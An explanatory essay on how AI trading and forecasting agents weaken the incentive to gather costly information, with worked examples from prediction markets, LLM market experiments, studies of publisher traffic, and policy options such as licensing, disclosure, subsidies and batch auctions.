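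Suppose a market on whether the heat-pump maker's orders will exceed some threshold has *b* = $1,000 and a starting price of 50 cents. After visiting the supplier, the analyst puts the chance at 90%. She buys 2,197 contracts for $1,609, which raises the price to 90 cents. She gains $588 if she is right and loses $1,609 if she is wrong, so on her own estimate she expects to make $368. She would expect less if she stopped at 80 cents or went on to 95, so under this rule she does best by moving the price to exactly her own estimate. This holds for someone who trades only once, but Chen and Pennock warn that a trader who plans to come back may first mislead the others and then profit from correcting their mistakes.

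The sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last prices. If one trader raises the price from 50 to 80 cents and another raises it from 80 to 90, they gain $470 and $118 when the event happens, the same $588 in total. The sponsor loses most when the price of the correct outcome ends at $1. If all outcomes start with equal prices, this maximum loss is *b* times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, or $693 here.

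So the sponsor pays whoever moves the price towards the truth, regardless of how they knew. The payment doesn't depend on how much it cost to discover a new fact. If the analyst's visit was equally likely to lead her to a probability estimate of 90% or 10%, she could expect to earn $368 from it, but her research cost $60,000. To cover that, the sponsor would need a *b* of about $163,000 and would risk losing $113,000.

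AI agents would make the visit more expensive to fund. Suppose they read the job advertisements and grant figures first and raise the price to 80 cents, and that a visit would still move the probability to either 90% or 10%. With *b* at $1,000, the analyst now expects to earn only $175. To pay for her visit, the sponsor would have to risk $237,000, and slightly more than half of the expected payout would go to agents that had only read public records. The rule still rewards checking the agents' forecasts, but over four fifths of the analyst's $175 comes from the one-in-eight chance of finding that the records misled everyone.

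An agent can even earn the reward by copying a price from another market, without any research on heat pumps. If the same contract trades at 80 cents on Polymarket and 50 cents in the sponsored market, a program that moves the sponsored market's price to 80 cents expects to gain $193, provided that Polymarket's price is accurate.

### What automated traders earn

Some of the arbitrage on Polymarket does not require forecasting the event. In an election with three candidates, a bet against A and a bet against B together pay $1 if either of them wins and $2 if C wins. That is the same as $1 in cash plus a bet on C, and Polymarket lets traders swap the two bets for the cash and the bet on C at any time. If the bets against A and B cost $1.25 together and a bet on C sells for 30 cents, a trader who buys the two bets, swaps them, and sells the bet on C makes 5 cents immediately. Polymarket offers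 no swap in the other direction, so traders who exploit the opposite price gap usually have to wait for the result.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, searched 259 million trades for both kinds of arbitrage and estimated total profits of $1.12 million. All but $32,000 came from the instant swap. In a separate sample from April and May 2026, price gaps were much rarer in the direction where the swap was possible. Arbitrage therefore makes these prices more consistent when traders can get their money back quickly.

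Gebele and colleagues didn't identify which traders were programs. But they counted a swap only if the trader had acquired the necessary bets within about the previous ten seconds, which few people could do by hand. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, a paper from 2025, likewise describes arbitrage on Polymarket as requiring fast trading across several markets. The profits average about $34 per event across the 32,702 events studied, too little to have taken much from anyone who investigates. The estimate excludes bets between Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, and profits from reading news first.

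Forecasting may pay much better. A start-up founder told Alexander (2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. People whose agents lost money have less reason to talk about it, so this is weak evidence of how the average agent performs.

The evidence about human traders is better. Bossaerts and co-authors studied real markets that used Hanson's rule and identified the informed traders by how they traded. According to the summary in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), these traders were a small minority, only they earned the profits expected of informed traders, and markets that included them forecast better. A market's accuracy can therefore depend on a few people, and it might suffer if AI agents took these traders' profits without supplying the information they had.

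### Whether AI agents can pool what they know

An overseer could also let AI agents do all the trading and give each one different confidential records. The price would combine those records only if the agents could infer from the price what the others had seen. Galanis tested this in January 2026 in 1,772 markets that used Hanson's rule. In each market, three agents took turns trading on a yes-or-no question, and their pooled information always determined the answer.

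In one version, each agent knew one of three facts, and the answer was yes only if all three were true. The first agent, knowing its own fact was true, should have set the price at 25%, because the other two facts each had an even chance. The second should have understood that a price of 25% rather than zero meant the first fact was true, and raised the price to 50%. The third could then raise it to 100%. In the hardest version, each agent knew two of the facts, and the answer was yes if exactly two were true. The price should have stayed at 50% for two turns, and the third agent had to work out the answer from the unchanged price.

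The median market gave the correct answer a probability of nearly 100% in the two easiest versions, 73% in the version with three facts that all had to be true, and 50% in the hardest. The agents did no better in another 1,728 markets where they first read a summary of the earlier results. Letting them post public comments didn't help either. Traders lost an average of £46 each, whereas ideal traders would have gained £25 each from the market maker.

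In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. The table compares them with the four most capable teams from January. A price counts as correct if it ended within ten percentage points of the true answer.

| Result | Best January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, easiest version | 66% | 81% |
| Correct, second version | 87% | 100% |
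| Correct, third version | 44% | 51% |
| Correct, hardest version | 22% | 17% |
| Price near 50%, hardest version | 56% | 66% |

A trader loses little when a price ends near 50%, but an overseer can't tell from that price whether the evidence was evenly balanced or the agents failed to combine it. Newer models may do better on the hardest version of the experiment. The agents also received their information for free, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would pay for it.

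### Judging evidence and knowing what to look for

When the evidence is public, forecasting agents are now about as good as skilled people. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts their latest lead at 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar tie on its own test in July. De Neufville works with a company that builds forecasting agents, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

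Market prices have been harder for AI models to match. In *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), the market's probabilities had an average squared error of 0.116 on 293 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.195 for the best model's. Always answering 50% would give 0.25. But the models couldn't search the web and had at most ten news articles per question, while traders could use anything they knew.

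The main purpose of the test was closer to the heat-pump analyst's work. For each question, the models had to name a smaller question whose answer would come out within a given 30-day period and change people's minds about the larger one. For a question about a recession, that might be whether investment in data centres will fall. Dai and colleagues then measured how far the Polymarket price moved when the answer came out, using the same formula that gave the analyst's expected profit of $368. The best of the eight models narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing, and the weaker ones did not clearly beat it.

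The models of early 2026 were far better at judging evidence than at identifying which evidence to look for. The test had no human participants, so people might find the second task just as hard. More capable models scored higher, and later ones may have improved. For now, the result is a reason to doubt that agents would replace investigators as readily as they replace forecasters.

### A price with no new facts behind it

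Prediction markets can give a regulator or a board a useful outside check. Diercks, Katz and Wright, whom Galanis cites, found that Kalshi's prices forecast US inflation and economic growth about as accurately as professional forecasters, or more so.

The check is much less useful if the traders know only what the company has said. For example, agents might trade a contract on whether the heat-pump maker will have to recall its pumps. If they read only the company's filings, which don't mention the seals, the price might settle at 2 cents. The board could then take the price as confirmation that the product is sound, even though it reflects only what the company itself reported.

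Weller's study of algorithmic trading found a partial loss of this kind in share markets. In prediction markets, such a loss remains a theoretical risk, because none of the evidence above measures whether people stop investigating when AI agents enter the market.

Field evidence shows that a prediction market's price can stay wrong for a long time. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly changed the prices in 817 markets, and Galanis reports that the effect was still there after 60 days. A company could similarly move a price to make an embarrassing event look unlikely. With *b* at $1,000, pushing the price from 50 to 10 cents would cost it at most $1,609. A trader who knew that 50% was right could expect to earn $511 by moving the price back, so the manipulation creates some incentive to correct it. But that helps only if somebody follows the question closely enough to know the price is wrong.

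### Forecasters who copy

An overseer might ask several forecasting agents for a second opinion on a market price. If the agents look up the price and report something close to it, she may mistake one source for several. Under Hanson's rule, a trader who leaves the price unchanged earns nothing, but a client who pays per forecast would be paying for copies of the price.

Agents can also copy each other's evidence. A report that is three times as likely to appear when an event is coming as when it isn't should raise a 50% forecast to 75%. If two more websites repeat the report and a forecaster treats all three as independent, the forecast rises to 96%.

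Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, simulated how repeated reports could damage a market. Traders bet on up to 60 contracts about whether a dataset would come out within 12 days. A monitor searched for evidence, and a reviewer decided which contracts should pay. When the sponsor paid the monitor for every report, the monitor also posted repeats, which used up the reviewer's time. The reviewer settled an average of 2.22 contracts wrongly in each simulated world, compared with 0.80 when the sponsor paid only for new evidence. The simulation used no language models, and Chen and colleagues say that the repeats were largely built into it, because they had programmed the monitor to maximize its number of reports.

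Two Claude models then read news items written for six of these worlds. Repeated items barely changed the accuracy of their forecasts. The stronger model's squared error rose from 0.139 to 0.145, and the weaker model's fell from 0.151 to 0.150. Both models apparently recognized most of the repeats as old news, though the items came from templates and were more regular than real reporting. How the sponsor paid for evidence may still have affected who made money. Traders represented by the stronger model earned clearly more than those represented by the weaker one when the monitor's pay depended on new evidence, but not when the monitor earned a fee for every report.

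So far, the harm from repeated evidence has been shown only in a theoretical model, and the first test with real language models found little of it. Shared errors are better established, since researchers have measured them directly in agents that run on the same or similar models. Adding forecasters doesn't always help, either. In the Metaculus results, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots, though weak bots could have lowered the team's score even without any copying.

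### A price that anticipates the response

Even well-informed, independent traders can produce a price that an overseer misreads, because they also predict what she will do. A bank's shares might be worth $20 if its loans are sound, $12 if they are somewhat bad and $6 if they are very bad. The regulator wants to step in only if the loans are very bad, and her help would add $6 to the share price. If traders expect her to help, the worst bank's shares also trade at $12, and she can't tell it from a bank that needs no help. If she therefore does nothing at $12, the worst bank's shares fall to $6. At $6 she would step in, so traders expect a rescue and the price returns to $12.

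Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, found that whether an overseer can escape this circle depends on how much she already knows. If her own inspections are fairly precise, she can tell the two banks apart and learn the rest from the price. If they are moderately precise, she may misread the price and step in too often or too rarely. If they are poor, she can't use the price to carry out her preferred policy at all. The market therefore makes a regulator's own inspectors more useful but can't replace them. Traders in this model already know the bank's condition perfectly, so replacing them with better AI forecasters would not help.

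Bond and colleagues suggest that the supervisor could also watch several of the bank's securities, publish what she knows, or open a prediction market on whether she will step in. In the example, a share price of $12 together with a 95% chance of a rescue in the prediction market would identify the worst bank.

Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, adds noise traders to the problem and finds that they can sometimes let the regulator learn something from prices when she would otherwise learn nothing. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, noise keeps informed trading profitable. Siemroth also finds that a regulator whose decisions strongly affect prices should publish her information before trading starts, because uncertainty about what she will do makes traders cautious.

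An expected intervention also reduces the reward for investigating. Someone who discovers the bank's very bad loans and sells its shares short at $20 makes $14 a share if the price falls to $6, but only $8 if a rescue keeps it at $12. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) show in a model that informed investors who expect intervention trade less on bad news, which is the news an overseer most needs. For a related reason, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) concludes that a government can sometimes do better by committing to rely less on prices.

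Prices anticipate official help. When the Federal Reserve announced in March 2020 that it would buy corporate bonds, their total value rose by hundreds of billions of dollars, although the Fed ended up buying less than $15 billion of them. It is harder to show that this anticipation has misled a regulator. The price affects the regulator's decision and the expected decision affects the price, so the two may appear only weakly linked in the data. The evidence that prices stop being a useful signal, or that investors hold back bad news, comes from theoretical models.

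Automated monitors could make the problem worse, because traders can predict exactly how a fixed rule will respond. Suppose a monitor stops sales of a new heat pump whenever a contract on seal failures this winter rises above 20 cents. The analyst knows that the seals crack in frost, and the contract trades at 5 cents. If she pushes the price above 20 cents, the monitor stops sales, no seals fail and her contracts pay nothing. She therefore profits only if she keeps the price too low to trigger the monitor. If she stops at 19 cents, sales continue, and with *b* at $1,000 she gains about $1,335 when the seals fail.

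Hanson's rule also allows conditional bets, which would remove this perverse incentive. Traders could bet on whether the seals will fail if sales go ahead, and the market would cancel all bets if sales stopped. The analyst could then safely push the price to 90 cents. But the monitor would stop the sales, the market would return her money, and she would earn nothing for the discovery that prevented the failures.

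## Whether information can be paid for in other ways

Somebody could still pay the heat-pump analyst directly for a discovery that earns nothing in any market. Reporters, statistical offices, auditors and scientists already produce much of the information that traders and forecasting agents use, and their income comes from advertising, subscriptions, fees, grants and taxes rather than from trading.

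AI threatens some sources of income for information producers more than others. Taxes pay for official statistics, and companies pay for audits because the law requires them, whether or not anybody reads the results. Wei Li (2025), in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms”*, notes that patents, licences, subscriptions and grants pay for science, while news depends largely on attention. Science could end up in the same position as news if people started to access it mainly through AI systems.

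### How visits pay for news

The paper that Wei Li discussed, *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025), applies the logic of the 1980 paradox to news. Producers publish new information, and people spend time reading it. Total reading time is value × *I*^σ. Here *I* is the amount of new information from all producers together, and "value" measures how much people want it. σ lies between 0 and 1, so twice as much news attracts less than twice as much reading. (σ and ε had other meanings in the trading models.)

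AI platforms capture a share *m* of the reading time. The rest goes to producers as visits, in proportion to how much each one publishes, and advertisers pay for those visits. Publishing an amount *i* costs a producer (cost/ε) × *i*^ε. Because ε is greater than 1, each further story costs more than the last. Producers add stories until the next one would cost more than it earns. If everything they publish is true, this gives

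*I* = ((1 − *m*) × value / cost)^(1/(ε − σ))

Suppose ε is 2 and σ is 0.5, so the exponent is two thirds. If *m* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, producers keep half as much of people's reading time, and new information falls by about 37%. Visits fall by 60% rather than half, because people also read less when there is less to read. Output would recover if the cost of producing news halved or its value doubled. AI makes it cheaper to transcribe interviews and search records, but hardly reduces the cost of sending a reporter to a compressor factory.

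This calculation holds value and cost fixed. In the full model, both depend on society's stock of information, which grows with every report and shrinks as old reports go out of date. When information is plentiful, a smaller stock makes new reports more valuable relative to their cost, so the production of new information partly recovers. With the numbers that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet used to draw their graphs, raising *m* from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts new information by 25% at first but by 19% in the long run.

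Unlike in the 1980 model, the correction has a limit. Research requires existing knowledge, such as earlier stories and informed sources, so it becomes very expensive when little is left to build on. With the same numbers, the stock of information shrinks to zero once *m* exceeds about 0.5. Nobody has estimated the real values, though, and Wei Li complains that readers can't tell how large the effects might be.

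Jiasun Li's *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the 1980 paradox. Li argues that if people stopped creating, AI models would have only stale material to learn from, so human work would become valuable again. He expects human creators and AI to coexist, as active investors and index funds do. But that requires someone to pay for new work before an AI system can pass it on for free. If a reporter's story reaches every chatbot within minutes, the reporter may not earn more for it, even if such stories have become scarce.

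### When falsehoods are cheap

In a variant of the model, producers can also publish falsehoods. Let ω be the share of readers who can recognize a falsehood, and θ the cost of producing one relative to the cost of a true report. If all readers value new information equally, producers publish only the truth when ω + θ is greater than 1, and both truth and falsehoods when it is less than 1.

Suppose 60% of readers can tell the difference and a falsehood costs half as much as a true report. The sum is 1.1, so everything published is true. If AI then reduces the relative cost of a falsehood to 0.3, the sum falls to 0.9. With ε and σ as before, about 59% of new content is then false. Total content rises by 72%, but true information falls by 29%, even if AI platforms capture no more attention than before.

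Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are less certain about ω, because AI can help readers detect lies as well as help liars hide them. Their model also leaves out reputation, although a newspaper that publishes falsehoods may lose readers later.

### What has happened to publishers

In a randomized experiment described in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8%. The 1,065 users were no more satisfied with their searches and clicked on advertisements as often as before, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

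The effect on Wikipedia looks much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English articles with their German and French versions in 2024, when the summaries were standard in the United States but not in the European Union. Search traffic to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others. But only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole decline, their visits fell by 12% to 14%, even though many of their searches produced no summary.

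Earlier intermediaries, such as news aggregators, often helped publishers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies that found Spanish news sites lost traffic when Google News closed in Spain. A list of headlines makes people want to read the articles, but they may not need to if they get a complete answer from an AI.

Google sent 40% fewer visitors to hundreds of publishers in July 2026 than a year earlier, a decline twice as steep as the previous year's, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat in Abu-Fadel (2026), *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*. Chartbeat's data in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) show that search traffic fell over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. Chatbots replaced little of the lost traffic, since they sent less than 1% of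 referred visits.

Yet publishers' total page views fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considers normal for a year without major elections. More people came directly or through apps and email. The 6% drop is much smaller than the 60% fall in visits in the example above, although the steepest decline in search traffic came later.

The financial results are just as uneven. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by more than half in three years. *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026) reports that the Times earned $421.3 million from digital subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 14.6% more than a year earlier. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave subscriptions out of their model, so it probably overstates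 the danger to newspapers like the Times.

For traders, the losses at small publishers may matter more. A national newspaper is unlikely to cover a third shift at a compressor factory, but the local paper or a trade magazine might. Even a healthy press would only partly replace trading profits as an incentive to gather information, because it has to choose stories that enough people want to read. A trader can profit from a fact that interests nobody else if it eventually moves the price.

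### Making AI companies pay

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet distinguish two ways publishers lose income. Under the competitive effect, people shift time from news to AI platforms, which would hurt publishers even if the platforms copied nothing. Under the theft effect, the platforms also take publishers' reports without paying and use them to attract more readers. Licences and stronger intellectual property rights can remedy only the theft effect.

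In the example with *m* at 0.6, publishers would produce as much as they did at 0.2 if AI companies paid them two thirds of the revenue from the attention the companies captured. This assumes that a minute of attention earns publishers and AI companies the same amount. The payment would have to grow with each new report. A fixed annual fee might keep a publisher open, but it would not make the next investigation more profitable.

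Actual payments seem to be far smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon had agreed to pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, under 2% of the newspaper's current digital subscription revenue. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes a count of 99 deals in which training rights are becoming less important. The law professor Mark Lemley, quoted in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026), says the market for training licences is largely limited to famous news sources and companies that can bundle a lot of content, groups that do not include the local paper near the factory.

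Small publishers have little bargaining power because an AI company that wants a widely reported fact needs only one of the outlets that reported it. Some publishers, including the New York Times, have therefore joined a coalition called SPUR to try to agree on common licensing standards (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

Australia and Canada have also tried to strengthen publishers' bargaining position with laws that can force platforms into arbitration over payments for news. The laws brought newsrooms money at first but have recently begun to fail, according to *Failing to Save the Press*, a law review article. A platform can avoid paying by no longer carrying news, as Meta did in Canada in 2023.

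In June 2026, Britain's competition authority ordered Google to link clearly to publishers in its AI answers and to let them keep their content out. In Stronach's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*, the competition lawyer Tim Cowen objects that the rules give publishers no way to earn money from AI use. A publisher that opts out alone may also gain little, since Google can answer the same question from other publishers' reports.

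None of this would restore an investigator's trading profit. Copyright protects the wording of a report but not the facts in it, so an AI agent that reads about the third shift can buy shares without owing the reporter anything. Copyright also gives the heat-pump analyst no claim against a back-runner.

### Disclosure and public data

Regulators could instead require companies to publish more information, or publish it sooner. If the heat-pump maker had to report its orders every month, the share price would be wrong for a shorter time and nobody would need to count crates. Disclosure therefore mainly replaces foreknowledge that traders no longer gather. The company bears the cost, and its rivals see its orders too.

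Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal (2017), in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, found that after Britain made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007, more analysts covered companies and their forecasts became more accurate. This is evidence against the concern that compulsory disclosure could discourage private research by leaving investors less to find. Companies' investment hardly changed, so the reports may have helped investors more than managers.

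Disclosure can't reveal the faulty seals, because the company doesn't know about them. If it knew, it would have a reason to describe them vaguely.

Public data can support discovery as well. Nagaraj (2022), in *The Private Impact of Public Data*, studied satellite images from the US government's Landsat programme, which covered different regions at different times partly because of cloud cover. Once a region had been mapped, the rate of major gold discoveries there nearly doubled, and newcomers made a larger share of them. The images made private exploration more profitable by showing companies where to dig.

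Only some public data will have this effect. If an image shows where to dig, somebody still has to do the digging, but an image of a full factory yard gives every AI agent most of what an analyst would visit the factory to learn. In Dugast and Foucault's model, a cheap signal like the factory image can make careful research less profitable. Even then, people who use prices without trading would still have the data.

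### Paying for research directly

Governments have long subsidized information. The US Postal Act of 1792 let printers mail newspapers to each other for free and gave subscribers' copies a lower rate, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge* (2026), Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet propose using digital taxes to fund high-quality media through independent institutions.

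Government funding can expose media to political influence. In Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, the interviewer says government advertising sometimes provides 16% of a Spanish media company's revenue. Stiglitz agrees that officials can direct advertising to their friends, and prefers direct support with rules that protect independence. He points to Sweden and Britain, where public media are widely trusted.

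The sums may be affordable. Kadan and Manela's average of $3.5 million per stock would come to $14 billion a year for 4,000 companies, which is about eight times what the New York Times earns from digital subscriptions but a small item in the US federal budget. Deciding what to investigate is harder than finding the funding. Trading rewards anyone who turns out to be right, so no committee has to guess beforehand which topics, such as compressor seals, deserve attention.

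Rewards paid after the fact avoid some of that difficulty. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, and it has paid out over $2 billion. Unlike a market on seal failures, a similar reward for product defects could pay whoever found the faulty seals even if the warning prevented every failure. But someone has to verify each claim, and rewards tied to penalties pay only for evidence of wrongdoing. Finding good news, such as a factory's third shift, would still need another source of money. A subsidized prediction market could pay for good or bad news, but at the high cost worked out earlier.

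### Slowing down trade

Market rules could also protect the trading profit itself. In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and executes them together at one price. Traders who react to the same news within that interval compete on price, so being a microsecond faster gives them no advantage.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed this in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. They studied a futures contract and a fund that both follow the S&P 500, and whose prices briefly diverge whenever one moves first. The typical opportunity to profit from the gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Competition had made traders faster but had not reduced the total profit available, which was roughly $75 million a year for this pair alone.

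Batch auctions would repair the loss from sniping, but they would do much less about back-running that takes place over days.

A tax on each trade costs frequent traders the most. At 0.1%, the analyst would pay about $2,000 on her purchases, while a firm that bought the same value of shares a hundred times would pay over $200,000. But the tax also discourages noise trading. If the standard deviation of noise trades fell by a tenth, Kyle's one-period formula implies that her $120,000 gain would fall by $12,000, six times what she paid in tax. An AI agent that copied her and held the shares for months would pay no more in tax than she did.

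Experience with such taxes is discouraging. After Sweden doubled its tax to 2% in 1986, most trading in its most active shares moved to London. Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, found that the tax France introduced in 2012 reduced trading and made the market less liquid. Long-term investors came to hold more of the taxed shares, as supporters of the tax had hoped, but there was no sign that this improved the market. Gider and colleagues found that prices kept more information in markets with little fast trading. Two of those markets taxed every trade, but this supports the idea of a tax only indirectly.

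### Research that nobody needs to replace

The race to trade on price gaps between the two S&P 500 securities produces no information about companies. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) estimated in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. If AI agents or new rules made these races unprofitable, other investors would save money and nobody would have to fund a replacement for them.

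Some slower research is wasteful for the same reason. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that people may spend too much on information when the reward comes only from having it before others. Hirshleifer made this point about foreknowledge. The public may therefore have little reason to pay for the analyst's trip.

Duplicated research is harder to judge. Research is often wrong, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out that some duplication is then efficient. If ten funds send someone to the same factory, an AI agent that copied the first visitor would save the cost of the other nine visits. But the first visitor may have mistaken a backlog of undelivered compressors for strong demand, and nine copies of her trade would not correct the mistake.
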